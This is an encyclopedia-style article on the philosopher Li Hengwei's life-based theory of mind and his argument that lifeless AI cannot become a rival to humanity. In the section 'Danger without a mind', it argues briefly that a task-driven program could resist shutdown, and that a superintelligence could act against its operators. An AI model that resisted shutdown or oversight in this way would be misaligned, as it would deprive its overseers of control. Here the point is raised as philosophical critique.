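# Li Hengwei, philosopher of mind at Zhejiang University: career, work and views on artificial minds

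## Who is Li Hengwei, and what has he written and translated?

Li Hengwei (李恒威) is a Chinese philosopher of mind and a professor at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. He writes about consciousness, the body's role in thinking, and how mind relates to life. In his 2023 book, he argues that mind is a phenomenon of living things. If he is right, a machine that is not alive could be very intelligent and still have no mind. Li thinks that people who fear AI as an independent rival to humanity have overlooked this.

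Little about Li's life is available in English. His degrees, supervisors and appointment dates are unconfirmed, and the most reliable dates in his career come from the author notes that journals print with his papers.

Those papers start from a dispute about what thinking is. On the computational view, the mind holds internal states that stand for things in the world (representations) and transforms them by rules, much as a program transforms data. The body supplies the input and carries out the result. Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body and its activity, and not only on computation in the brain. The philosopher Evan Thompson, reviewing a book by Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin (Thompson (2018), in *Evolving Enactivism*), separates the causal claim that the body beyond the brain contributes significantly to cognitive activity from the constitutive claim that the body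 is itself a proper part of the thinking system. When a child counts on her fingers, everyone agrees that the fingers help, but they disagree about whether moving them is part of the counting. The dispute matters for machines because the computational view fits well with functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state is defined by what it does, so that silicon might realise it as well as nerve cells. But examples of bodily influence do not refute functionalism without further philosophical argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*.

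Chinese psychologists and philosophers were taking up this dispute when Li Hengwei began to publish on it. In *Cognitive Revolution and Second-Generation Cognitive Science*, the psychologist Li Qiwei (2008) of East China Normal University argued that computational psychology could not avoid treating the mind as disembodied, and neither could connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple linked units. He expected a "second-generation" cognitive science of body and situation to gain ground, though he also held that physiology is necessary but not sufficient for mind. In *认知科学革命中的针尖对麦芒*, a review of the Chinese edition of Lawrence Shapiro's book on embodied cognition, Zhang (2015) wrote that the blind worship of the new approach had faded and that neither side seemed able to win outright.

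### Posts and the Center

Li's earliest firmly dated affiliation is from December 2007, when *Representation and development of cognition* (Li and Huang, 2007) listed both authors at Zhejiang University's Center for the Study of Language and Cognition. By September 2020 Li was a professor in both the philosophy department and the Center, according to the author note to *Post-human Social Landscapes and Artificial Intelligence* (Li and Wang, 2020). *Posthuman Views of Mind in Life* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a review of his 2023 book, also describes him as a professor at Zhejiang.

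The Center began in 2005 as a research base under the second phase of the 985 Project, a state programme that gave extra money to leading Chinese universities. Zhejiang University's *Center for the Study of Language and Cognition* (2019) lists one academician, 12 professors, and 20 associate professors, researchers and support staff. The Center's fields include linguistics, philosophy, psychology, economics, computer science and neuroscience. The university's Chinese introduction, *浙江大学语言与认知研究中心简介*, gives the Center's purpose as finding a way to combine the humanities and social sciences with the natural sciences that suits Chinese conditions. It lists seven research directions, including the evolution of the Chinese language and script, social cognition, and the computational modelling of language. Li's subjects fit most easily under another of the seven, "mind, language and behaviour".

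The same introduction names Huang Huaxin as the Center's director and the scientist Tang Xiaowei as chair of its academic committee. Both wrote papers with Li. Senior colleagues therefore shared in his early criticism of the computational theory of mind, although the Center's own tasks included computational modelling.

### Books and papers

In 2007, China Social Sciences Press published Li's first known book, 《“生活世界”复杂性及其认知动力模式》 (roughly, *The Complexity of the "Life-World" and Its Cognitive Dynamic Model*). "Life-world" is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's term for the everyday world as people live in it, before any science describes it. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their publications, the book was a product of the Center and of a provincial research project.

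In their paper from the same year, Li and Huang reject two positions. The first is symbolism, the classical view that cognition consists of operations on internal symbols. The second is a strong form of dynamical systems theory. Dynamicists describe an agent as a system whose state changes continuously, with brain, body and surroundings all acting on one another, and the strong form holds that this coupling is so tight that the agent needs no internal representations of the world. Li and Huang argue that representation is necessary for cognition but not sufficient, and that cognition develops through three levels: sensorimotor activity, representation in images and representation in language. As an illustration, an infant might first reach for a toy, later picture it when it is out of sight, and later still ask for it by name.

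This is a moderate position. Hutto and Myin, for instance, hold that the most basic minds have no representational content, and a philosopher who thinks cognition requires representation cannot agree. The argument so far doesn't rule out a thinking machine either. The three-level scheme leaves open whether a robot with sensors, a memory for images and a command of language could pass through the same levels.

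The work probably won a national prize. Zhejiang University's *Representation and Cognitive Development* (2010) records a second prize in philosophy in the fifth round of the national awards for humanities and social science research at Chinese universities. The notice doesn't include an author's name, but the title, the three levels and the middle course between symbols and strong coupling are all nearly the same as in Li's work. The university also states in its summary that an intelligent agent cannot represent its environment in isolation from it, a point that recurs in Li's later work.

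A year later, Li, Wang and Tang broke more sharply with computation in *Representation, receptivity, and verbal thought* (表征、感受性和言语思维, 2008), which argues that the computational theory of mind leaves out how thinking feels to the thinker. "Receptivity" is a poor translation of 感受性, which here means qualia, the felt qualities of experience. On their account, human experience is "for me" from the start, and this gives thinking its direction and meaning. They therefore include emotion, mood and will in cognition, whereas the classical theory treated them as side issues. A human being, they write, does more than compute, unlike a computer. They propose extending the older theory rather than discarding it, and they hold that the brain and body process information and produce the "for me" quality at the same time.

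Most of the paper's detail concerns thinking in words. Li and his colleagues separate generating a thought, which is individual and centred on meaning, from expressing it, which must follow shared grammar for others to understand. They find three tensions between the two. Thought is personal but language is shared, a meaning comes as a whole but signs come one after another, and a person can form unlimited thoughts but grammar has a finite set of rules. They think these tensions drive the development of verbal thinking. The account still relies on the three levels of 2007, since a thought can express its meaning as a schema of bodily movement, a mental image or language.

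His next known papers range more widely. In 2011, he and Xu Cihua asked whether metaphor shares a mechanism with abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. They suggest that both work by finding similarities. A 2012 paper with Li Hengxi starts from Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order volition, a person's wish that a particular desire should be the one that moves them to act. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette but want a different desire to guide what they do. The two argue that when desires conflict, the real conflict is between second-order volitions, not between the first-order desires themselves.

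In 2017 Li published two short pieces with Dong Da. One is a favourable review of a book by Georg Northoff, a neuroscientist, psychiatrist and philosopher who studies disordered brains to understand the relation between brain and environment. The other is a commentary on Konrad Werner's article about cognitive niches. Li and Dong grant that formal ontology, the exact study of notions such as part, connection and location, could be useful for studying these niches, but warn that it involves more than writing claims in logical notation.

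Artificial intelligence becomes prominent in Li's work with the 2020 paper, which sorts possible posthuman societies into three kinds, and the 2023 book, *The Biotic View of Mind and Issues of Posthuman Society*. The book has an introduction and nine chapters, four about mind and life and four about AI, cyborgs and posthuman society. The last chapter takes up C. P. Snow's complaint that scientists and literary intellectuals form two separate cultures, using biology and phenomenology (the study of first-person experience) as examples of the two. The choice fits Li's long attachment to a centre whose purpose is to join them.

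| Year | Authors | Work | Publisher or journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Li | 《“生活世界”复杂性及其认知动力模式》 (book) | China Social Sciences Press |
| 2007 | Li and Huang | Representation and development of cognition | Frontiers of Philosophy in China 2(4), 583–600 |
| 2008 | Li and colleagues | 表征、感受性和言语思维 | Journal of Zhejiang University (Humanities and Social Sciences) 38(5), 26–33 |
| 2011 | Li with Xu Cihua | Abduction and metaphor | Frontiers of Philosophy in China 6(3), 480–491 |
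| 2012 | Li with Li Hengxi | Second-Order Volition and Conflict between Desires | Open Journal of Philosophy 2(1), 25–31 |
| 2017 | Li with Dong Da | Neuro-philosophy and the healthy mind (review) | Philosophical Psychology 31(1), 154–158 |
| 2017 | Li with Dong Da | A Note on Introducing Formal Ontology to Constructivists | Constructivist Foundations 12(3), 302–303 |
| 2020 | Li and Wang | 后人类社会图景与人工智能 | Journal of East China Normal University (Philosophy and Social Sciences) 52(5), 80–89 |
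| 2023 | Li | The Biotic View of Mind and Issues of Posthuman Society (book, in Chinese) | China Social Sciences Press |
| 2025 | Li with Zhang Jing | Unveiling the mysterious veil of consciousness | Philosophical Psychology 38(5), 2452–2456 |

The list is surely incomplete. The entries for 2011, 2012, 2017 and 2025 come from PhilPeople, which includes little of what Li has published in Chinese. It omits the 2008 and 2020 papers and the 2023 book, so the gap between 2012 and 2017 does not mean he stopped writing. The directory also lists under his name a paper on imaging single proteins by electron tomography, which is almost certainly by someone else with the same name.

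### Translations

Li's translations are harder to document than his own writing. The most likely candidates are the Chinese editions of *The Embodied Mind* and *Mind in Life*, but his part in them is unconfirmed. Both books matter to his work whether or not he translated them. Liu and colleagues use *Mind in Life* to explain the central terms of his 2023 book, including its definition of a living system.

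Thompson wrote *The Embodied Mind* with Francisco Varela and Eleanor Rosch. It appeared in English in 1991, was among the first books to propose the embodied approach, and drew on phenomenology and Buddhist practice as well as science. The three called their position enaction. On this view, a creature and its world depend on each other, and the creature brings its world forth by acting in it with a body, rather than forming a picture in its head of an independent world outside. They also insisted that a science of mind has to include lived human experience, and Li, Wang and Tang made a similar demand of the computational theory in 2008.

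In the later book, *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson moves from the body to life itself, arguing that wherever there is life there is mind. He holds that minds organise themselves on the same principles as living things, and that the organisation of a mind is an enriched version of the organisation of a cell. He wanted to shed light on the "explanatory gap", the difficulty of seeing how consciousness could belong to the biological world. Chinese readers who knew the embodied approach mainly as a dispute within psychology would find a much larger claim in this book, with direct consequences for machines that are not alive.

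### Students and collaborators

None of Li's younger co-authors is confirmed to have been his student. Wang Haosheng, who wrote the 2020 paper with him, was then a doctoral student in the same department and Center, but the journal's note does not list a doctoral supervisor. Zhang Jing, who reviewed Shapiro in 2015, was then a doctoral student in philosophy at Zhejiang and in psychology at Leiden, and is probably the Zhang Jing named on the 2025 paper.

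Dong Da is in all likelihood the Da Dong of Shaoxing University who, with three others, reviewed Li's 2023 book. This affects how far to trust their review, which is the fullest account of the book in English. The review recommends the book highly and raises no objection to it, so it is useful for learning what Li argues but is weak evidence of whether he is right.

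## What does he mean by calling mind a phenomenon of life?

Li Hengwei means at least that nobody can understand the mind without understanding living things. He almost certainly also means that nothing lifeless has a mind. It is less clear whether he thinks everything alive has one, including bacteria, and that is the hardest version of the view to defend.

In their review of the 2023 book, Liu and colleagues cite specific pages only four times. One citation is to page 1, where the biotic view of mind is defined as an attempt to understand the mind's nature and functions from the standpoint of life's continuity, well-being, adaptation and evolution. The rest of the review is mostly paraphrase, and the reviewers argue for the view themselves in their closing discussion, so some of what they credit to the biotic view may be more theirs than Li's.

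### Experience before reflection

In 2008, long before Li wrote a book about life, he, Wang and Tang called the "for me" quality of experience the origin of cognition. They thought the computational theory missed this quality because of an objectivist view of meaning. Roughly, this is the view that a symbol means what it stands for, no matter who uses it, so "dog" means the same to someone who was bitten as a child as to someone who breeds spaniels. Li and his co-authors think a person also has a more basic connection of meaning with the world, and that thinking starts from that connection.

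Phenomenologists distinguish two ways of being aware of one's own experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, pre-reflective self-consciousness is the implicit awareness people have before they reflect. Reflection is a further act that takes an experience as its object, and it is possible only because of that implicit awareness. A woman with toothache feels the pain without having to think about it, and she reflects on it when the dentist asks how bad it is. Li, Wang and Tang seem to mean the pre-reflective kind, since they place the "for me" quality at the very beginning of conscious experience.

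If they are right, a scientist who records only behaviour and brain activity leaves out part of what needs explaining, and someone has to describe experience from the inside. Francisco Varela's work on the experience of time, which Thompson discusses in *Mind in Life*, is an example of how this might work. Varela began with Husserl's description of how our experience of the present includes a sense of what has just passed and what is about to come, as when we hear a melody rather than separate notes. He then looked for a similar structure in the changing activity of the brain. The philosopher Charles Siewert, who reviewed the book, notes that such a match might be only a similarity in structure. Thompson hopes it will explain something but does not argue this in detail.

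Another of Siewert's doubts applies directly to Li. Thompson holds that people experience their feelings "as mine" without turning them into objects of attention. Siewert finds it unclear what this means, or why the experience of one's own body should include it. A toothache certainly hurts, but it is a further claim that the pain also has a quality of being *for me*, and Li's account of cognition starts from that claim.

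### Which continuity thesis does he hold?

Liu and colleagues ascribe to Li the strong thesis of life-mind continuity, which in their wording is that life is necessary and sufficient for mind. They take this thesis and two others from a 1994 paper by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith on Herbert Spencer and John Dewey. The weak thesis is that anything with a mind is alive. The methodological thesis is that understanding the mind requires understanding its role in the whole living system.

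Godfrey-Smith's own strong thesis is instead that life and mind share an abstract pattern of organisation, and that the pattern in minds is an enriched version of the one in living things generally. Thompson says nearly the same. But shared organisation does not make life sufficient for mind, just as a village is not a city even though the two have much of their organisation in common and the city's is richer.

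| Claim | Does a bacterium have a mind? | Could something lifeless have a mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: anything with a mind is alive | Open | No |
| Strong, as Liu and colleagues word it: life is necessary and sufficient for mind | Yes | No |
| Strong, as Godfrey-Smith meant it: mind is an enriched form of life's organisation | Depends on how much enrichment a mind needs | Only if it could have that organisation without being alive |
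| Methodological: understanding mind requires understanding its role in living systems | Open | Open |

Other philosophers use the same labels differently. In *Examining the Continuity between Life and Mind* (2021), Wiese and Friston take the weak thesis to entail that every living system has a basic mind. On the weak thesis in the table, every mind has a living body, but a living thing need not have a mind. Sebastian Oest, in *Life–Mind Continuity*, argues that the usual classifications are ambiguous, partly because people start with different ideas of what a mind is. He would separate extensional claims, about whether the same things are alive and have minds, from claims about categories and about systems.

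So the word "strong" does not settle what Li believes. His definition on page 1 is closest to the methodological thesis, since it recommends a standpoint for studying the mind. The reviewers add the weak thesis when they state that the mind is in essence a phenomenon of organic beings. They do not quote Li as saying that life is enough for a mind, and his case against a machine rival depends only on the weak thesis.

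### A bacterium and a thermostat

Any of these theses needs an account of what life is. Li uses the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Varela developed. Liu and colleagues give it as three criteria, which they take from Thompson:

- The system has a semipermeable boundary, which lets some things through and keeps others out.
- A network of reactions inside the boundary produces the boundary.
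- The same network includes reactions that regenerate the system's components.

A bacterium meets all three criteria. Its membrane lets in sugar and other nutrients and keeps its large molecules from drifting away. Enzymes inside the cell make the membrane's fats and proteins, and the cell makes the enzymes from those nutrients. The enzymes would disperse without the membrane, which would itself fall apart without them. By the same criteria, Siewert explains, amoebas are alive but crystals and viruses are not. A crystal grows without this inner chemistry, and a virus depends on a host cell to make its parts.

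Many bacteria also swim towards sugar. The cell compares the sugar concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. If it is rising, the cell swims for longer before it turns.

A thermostat also regulates something, by comparing the room's temperature with a set value and switching the heating on or off. But a factory made its casing and parts, someone had to choose the set value, and the thermostat cannot replace a worn contact. If the room freezes, the thermostat may keep working, whereas a bacterium that stops finding food eventually stops rebuilding itself and dies. The bacterium depends on the sugar for its survival in a way that the thermostat does not depend on the temperature.

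Liu and colleagues call this kind of goal intrinsic teleonomy, meaning that the aim of the system's activity comes from its own organisation. The aim is to keep its self-regulating balance intact, which they describe as the highest biological value. That seems too simple, because Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die, and evolution has favoured salmon that do so. Li's own definition mentions evolution and adaptation as well as well-being, so it can cover such cases, but he would then need to say which of these has priority when they conflict.

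Thompson does not think that self-production alone amounts to cognition. A system that only repaired its own boundary would have what he calls minimal autopoiesis. It has cognition, in a broad sense, when it also responds to changes around it flexibly enough that its behaviour counts as going well or badly by its own standard. On this account the bacterium is alive because it rebuilds itself, and it has some claim to cognition because it swims towards the sugar. Siewert wants a much fuller account of how such a standard emerges from flexible behaviour, and he is right to ask, because the whole contrast with the thermostat depends on it.

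According to Liu and colleagues, Li's account of the origin and evolution of life also draws on Hans Jonas, a philosopher who saw an organism's concern for its own existence in its metabolism, and on Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who traced emotions to ancient parts of the brain.

### Knowledge and prediction in the service of life

Self-production defines a living thing but doesn't explain what it needs knowledge for. As Liu and colleagues present it, Li's answer is pragmatist. Representations and models are instruments that matter because of what they bring about through action in the service of life. An organism cannot survive just by perceiving its surroundings and manipulating representations of them, because it eventually has to move something, even if only itself. Organisms therefore evolved loops in which sensing guides movement and movement changes what they sense next, and in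 these loops cognition and action are inseparable.

This fits Li's earlier work quite well. Li and Huang did not think representation was enough for cognition, and the pragmatist view suggests that an organism must also be able to use its representations to live. This view gives the sensorimotor level of their scheme a biological purpose as well.

The mechanism is predictive processing, the theory that an organism predicts what it will sense and then works to reduce its errors. Liu and colleagues describe the organism's model as covering what is in the environment, how to respond to it, and what the response will feel like. When events match the prediction, life goes on smoothly. When they don't, the organism can revise its model or change the situation, as Li says on page 45 of the book. A person walking downstairs in the dark revises her model of the staircase when she expects another step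 and meets the floor. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can change the situation by putting on a coat.

For Li, the entire system of prediction exists to help the organism survive and do well. Critics of predictive processing often object that a creature whose only goal was to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Li can answer that reducing error is only a means to survival and doing well, and that the creature would starve in the room however accurate its predictions were.

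Neither pragmatism nor predictive processing shows that only living things have minds. A robot vacuum cleaner has a map of the flat that is useful only because it guides the cleaning, and the robot can correct the map after bumping into a chair. Li can reply that the map does not serve the robot's life, since the robot is not alive. But then his argument rests on autopoiesis, and the other two theories add little to it. Liu and colleagues also introduce predictive processing as a theory about humans or "higher organisms", so it gives little support to the idea that a bacterium has a mind.

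### Does self-maintenance explain feeling?

A critic can accept all of this and still ask why any of it should feel like something. Thompson expects philosophers such as David Chalmers to raise this objection using zombies, imaginary beings that have whatever kind of self-organisation supposedly constitutes consciousness but have no experience at all. If that description makes sense, the organisation and the experience are different things. Perhaps a law of nature ties them together, but nobody has shown that one *is* the other.

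Thompson replies that zombies stop making sense once we look closely at perception. When a person walks around a table, its appearance keeps changing, yet she sees a single stable table. Following Husserl, he argues that she can do this only because she also experiences her own posture and movement. A being with exactly our perceptual abilities would therefore have bodily experience, so it could not be a zombie.

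Siewert grants that conscious creatures perceive in this way, but he thinks we can still conceive of a being that moves around and responds as we do although nothing looks or feels any way to it. To rule that out, Thompson would have to show that we cannot conceive of the relevant movements without including the experience of making them. This seems right, so the gap largely remains.

Liu and colleagues do not report any reply from Li to this objection. In 2008 Li, Wang and Tang said the "for me" quality arises alongside information processing, but the critic already accepts that the two go together. Li could borrow Thompson's reply, but it would have the same weakness. He could also make the weaker claim that life is required for experience but does not explain it. But if self-maintenance does not explain why anything is felt, it is hard to see why only self-maintaining things should feel.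 Every creature we confidently call conscious is alive, but each also has a nervous system, so the same evidence would equally support the view that experience requires nerves.

*Whether Life Understanding is Helpful for Mind Understanding* (2021), a Chinese critique published two years before Li's book, finds the same weak point in autopoietic enactivism, the tradition of Varela and Thompson on which Li draws. It argues that the tradition gets from life to experience by an unsound analogy. It also argues that autopoiesis is too complex to be the basic property of life and cognition, and doubts that its logic extends from one to the other. It traces both problems to a tension between starting with biology and starting with the human case. Li's work has this tension too, since he began with human experience in 2008 and with the living organism in 2023.

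The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues more cautiously, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, that consciousness is *more likely* a property of life than of computation. Because this is a claim about likelihood, it doesn't require proof that life constitutes experience. Li could adopt it without giving up much, though he could no longer say that mind is in essence a phenomenon of life.

### Do bacteria and plants have minds?

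If life is sufficient for mind, then bacteria and cabbages have minds. Many people will take this as a refutation. Li does not reply to this objection in the review, but others in the same tradition have offered two responses.

He could accept the conclusion and make it sound less odd by using Wiese and Friston's description of a basic mind as one whose states are directed at things without representing them. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient might have a mind in that sense without having any picture of sugar or anything we would call a thought. This would be awkward for Li if he still believes, as he did in 2007, that cognition requires representation. He would have to show that the bacterium represents something, or say that it has a mind but does not cognise.

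Alternatively, Li could deny that life is sufficient for mind. Thompson calls the inwardness of simple organisms at least a precursor to the inwardness of consciousness, so feeling could have evolved later than life. Panksepp's work would fit this reply, since the emotions he studied depend on brains. Li would then hold the weak thesis, not the strong one his reviewers attribute to him.

The second reply is better, because the first uses "mind" in two senses. If a mind is only what a bacterium has, people learn very little from being told that machines lack one, since something could lack that and still reason, plan and perhaps even feel. If a mind includes felt experience, the claim about machines is more interesting, but nobody has shown that bacteria have minds in that sense, or that our own minds come from self-maintenance.

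### The "third culture"

In the book's last chapter Li looks for a "third culture" that would join phenomenology and biology. The biotic view is supposed to help because a biologist can study a living body from outside, while a person experiences it from within. Liu and colleagues list three approaches that he finds in cognitive science today. The first popularises scientific knowledge, which may widen the gap. The second unites what neuroscience, psychology and evolutionary biology have found about human nature, and the third extends neuroscience into other subjects. All three start from the scientific side, and the review does not explain how phenomenology would correct the biology.

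## Why does he doubt that AI will become a living rival to humanity?

Li Hengwei thinks a machine would have to be alive to become humanity's rival, and that no amount of computing can make a machine alive. This is a good reply to people who expect a machine to become conscious, want to live and turn on its makers, but a much weaker one to people who worry that a machine with no wishes could do enormous damage.

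### Four kinds of threat

Liu and colleagues report that Li sorts the threats from AI into four kinds, according to what the human being and the AI are in each case. They give no examples from Li, so those in the table are only illustrations.

| Threat | The human being | The AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | A biological human | A tool | A fraudster uses AI to imitate a daughter's voice and asks her father for money |
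| Adaptive | A biological human | A workforce that replaces people | A translator loses her work to a program and cannot retrain in time |
| Conceptual | A human fused with AI, but still essentially biological | A part of the person | A man with a brain implant can't tell whether a decision was his own |
| Existential | A biological human whom the AI may wipe out | An independent life form superior to humans | Machines that want to survive seize the world's metals and power stations |

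On page 93 of the book, Li writes that the AI threat some people truly fear "lacks a solid theoretical basis". He attributes the fear to anthropomorphism, the habit of treating AI as if it were human. He is surely partly right. When a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off, readers easily picture a frightened creature, although the program learned those words from people who were afraid of dying. But the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, since people also anthropomorphise dogs, and dogs do get frightened. Li therefore needs an argument that AI could not become a living rival.

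Li also uses "existential" in an unusual way. In most writing on AI risk, an existential threat is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Li sorts threats by what the AI is, not by how much harm it does, so a plague that terrorists designed with an AI tool would be an instrumental threat under his scheme even if it killed everyone.

### Two arguments against the singularity

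The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and escapes human control. Li's criticism of it starts from the nature of life. Liu and colleagues give only his two conclusions, that mind is not the same as intelligence and that computation cannot realise metabolism, so a reader has to supply most of the steps. The first argument probably runs like this:

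1. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, whereas a mind also has feelings and aims of its own.
2. A system can have the ability without the feelings or the aims.
3. So a machine does not acquire a mind just by becoming more intelligent.
4. A rival to humanity, in Li's sense, would need a mind.
5. So even a superintelligent machine need not be a rival.

The second goes further, because it is meant to show that a computer *cannot* have a mind just by computing:

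1. Anything with a mind is alive.
2. Anything alive has a metabolism, which means that it takes in matter and energy and uses them to maintain and rebuild itself.
3. Computation cannot realise metabolism.
4. So computation alone cannot give anything a mind.

Li returned to the first distinction after the book, in *Consciousness Study as the Next Threshold of Artificial Intelligence* (Li and Ruan, 2024). The paper discusses the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who concludes from people with abnormal brains that consciousness can be separated from the contents of experience and that it is first of all a feeling. Gazzaniga describes the brain as modules arranged in layers and compares consciousness to bubbles in boiling water. Li and Ruan conclude that anyone who wants to build a conscious AI must first understand how consciousness differs from intelligence. Otherwise, they warn in their Chinese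 abstract, we will be confused about whether AI is conscious and whether it threatens human existence.

The English abstract ends differently, with the warning that without this distinction "inanimate silicon-based machines" will never be able to mimic our consciousness. This seems to imply that they might if the distinction is made, which fits poorly with a book in which mind belongs to living things. But mimicking consciousness is not the same as having it, and one line of an abstract is weak evidence that Li has changed his mind.

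The first argument is persuasive up to its third step. Chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they enjoy it. But believers in the singularity can agree. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving artificial agents will quickly become far more intelligent than the average person. Such agents wouldn't have to be alive or feel anything, so Li could be right about minds and the singularity could still arrive. The paper's objection is that defenders of the claim assume more growth in intelligence than they have given good reason to expect. This challenges the singularity more directly than Li's argument does, but further progress in AI could weaken it, whereas Li's argument is supposed to hold however intelligent machines become.

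### Is a mind more like a sum or like beer?

The third step of the second argument is true if "realise" means "actually carry out". A program can simulate a yeast cell, with one number for the sugar outside, another for the sugar inside and an equation for each reaction. When the simulated yeast ferments, the number for alcohol goes up, but the program doesn't make any alcohol. It doesn't build a membrane either. The computer takes in electricity but doesn't use it to grow new chips.

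This supports Li's view only if a mind is like fermentation in this respect. A program that simulates adding two and three really does add them. If minds are more like addition than fermentation, a good enough simulation of a mind would be a mind, even if nothing in the computer had a metabolism.

Some functionalists apply their view to computers. Wang and Ma (2023), of the philosophy department at Xiamen University, do so in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*. They compare a mental state to a mousetrap, which is anything that turns free mice into caught mice, whatever its material. Similarly, pain is whatever inner state results from injury and has the right effects on other states and on behaviour. In humans, that state might be the firing of certain nerve fibres. They think it could also be a state of a dog's different brain or an electronic state of a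 suitably programmed computer. They see no sufficient reason or evidence to rule out felt experience in future AI.

The mousetrap is an unfortunate example because a simulated mousetrap catches no mice. Wang and Ma could reply that a computer in a robot has real inputs and effects, so its inner states play a causal role in the world. I think that reply counters the simple objection that a simulation is not the real thing. It does not show that being in pain consists only of playing that causal role.

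It also does not refute Li's first premise. Wang and Ma add that people could not share feelings with one another, or with other animals, unless different bodies could realise the same mental state. But people and other animals are all alive, so Li can accept this too.

Wang Huaping of Sun Yat-sen University comes closer to supplying the reason Li needs. Ordinary software can be copied to a new machine when the old one breaks, but "mortal computation" belongs to one physical system and ends with it. In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang argues that consciousness depends on dissipative processes, which use up energy to stay organised, in a particular physical system. Copying the organisation of someone's brain would therefore not carry their consciousness over. If this is right, it is a serious problem for functionalism. But a candle flame is also a dissipative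 process and isn't alive, so the argument supports the need for the right physical process more than the need for a metabolism.

Anil Seth, a critic of conscious AI outside China, holds a view close to Li's. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he gives reasons to doubt that computation is sufficient for consciousness. He also develops the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, so he doesn't have to argue that bacteria are conscious. His conclusion is more modest than Li's. He thinks someone might build a conscious artefact, but that it may have to be closer to a living system than a conventional digital computer is.

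Experts disagree widely about whether and when AI will become conscious. In a January draft of *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a sceptical overview of the debate, Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. He also lists prominent theorists who think it is far off, if it is possible at all, including Seth and Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose continuity theses Li's reviewers borrow. Schwitzgebel argues from this disagreement that neither answer is obvious. That is a problem for Li, because his second argument needs its first premise to be true, not just reasonable to believe.

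Chinese philosophers are divided as well. Zhai (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Lacks Consciousness*, holds that consciousness emerges from biological processes in the brain's neurons, and that AI is a tool that extends human abilities. Wei (2024), in *Artificial Consciousness*, is more hopeful that conscious machines can be built, and sees knowing whether a machine is conscious as a central difficulty. Zhai reaches nearly the same conclusion as Li, but his emphasis on neurons would exclude bacteria from consciousness as well as computers.

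### Could someone build a living machine?

Even if Li is right that computation alone never produces life, someone might produce it another way. His criteria for life, which come from the theory of autopoiesis, don't require carbon or a living parent. If chemists mixed bottled ingredients into a droplet that met these criteria, it would be both artificial and alive. Seth also allows that life need not be carbon-based.

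A droplet could not rival humanity, but an engineer might one day connect artificial living tissue to a powerful computer. Li's second argument would not rule out a mind in the combined system, because the tissue would supply the metabolism.

Robots make his position harder still to defend. In an automated industry, robots could mine ore, refine it, make chips, build more robots, and repair the power stations and the walls around the site. The industry would take in matter and energy and use them to rebuild itself. If that counts as metabolism, a machine controlled by computers could be alive after all. If it doesn't, Li has to explain why reactions between molecules count and assembly by robots does not. He might say that an organism has to keep going or die, whereas a robot can be switched off for a year and started again. That difference holds in most cases, but human embryos can survive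 being frozen for years in clinics.

### Danger without a mind

Li defines the existential threat as AI becoming an autonomous life form, so by definition a machine that isn't alive cannot pose it. Viruses are not alive by his criteria either, yet smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

Li could reply that AI needs people to run power stations and make chips, just as a virus needs living hosts, so a lifeless machine that destroyed us would soon stop working. This is some comfort, but the machine could do terrible harm before it stopped, and a system that selected its actions well would have reason to keep the power on for as long as its task required.

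A machine also does not need a will to live to resist its operators. A program might rank possible actions by how likely they are to finish a task. If shutdown would leave the task unfinished, the program will rank actions that prevent shutdown higher, unless its designers have found a way to stop this. Li is right that people imagine fear and ambition in machines, but this argument for danger does not depend on machines having either.

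Li's first argument makes this worry more serious. If intelligence doesn't require a mind, then lacking one doesn't limit how intelligent a machine can become or how well it can plan. Wang and Ma, who expect superintelligent AI, think it could threaten people's autonomy, freedom and survival. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds across many general kinds of thinking. Because this definition is about performance, a lifeless system could meet it. Li's fourfold scheme has no obvious place for such a system if it acts against its operators' wishes, since it would be neither an obedient tool nor a new form of life.

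Seth is more cautious here. He thinks creating AI that merely seems conscious is a bad idea, so he does not consider a machine safe just because it lacks real consciousness.

### Three futures and the part left to choice

Li's work on posthuman society covers both what people may become and what machines may do. A posthuman society is one in which technology has changed what human beings are or their place in the world. In 2020 Li and Wang argued that intelligent technology had shaken the old humanist belief in a fixed human nature. They examined how people and technology change each other. For instance, people build navigation apps, lose the habit of reading maps, and then need apps designed for people who can't read maps.

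They describe three possible societies:

- In the Industry 4.0 society, humans stay in control of technology. The outlook behind it is anthropocentrism, which puts human beings at the centre.
- In the cyborg society, people merge with their technology. The outlook is transhumanism, which favours using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.
- In the technological singularity society, technology surpasses human abilities. Li and Wang link it to belief in the singularity, whereas Liu and colleagues, describing the 2023 book, link it to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

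Li divides the history of cyborgs, beings that combine a living body with technical parts, into three stages. In Cyborg 1.0, people communicate with machines and control them from outside. Cyborg 2.0 comes from the space age and attaches the machine more closely to the body. In Cyborg 3.0, the "natural-born cyborg", machines connect directly to the brain and nervous system and affect thought and emotion. The label is slightly odd, because the philosopher Andy Clark made it famous by arguing that tools as simple as pen and paper already make humans cyborgs, without implants.

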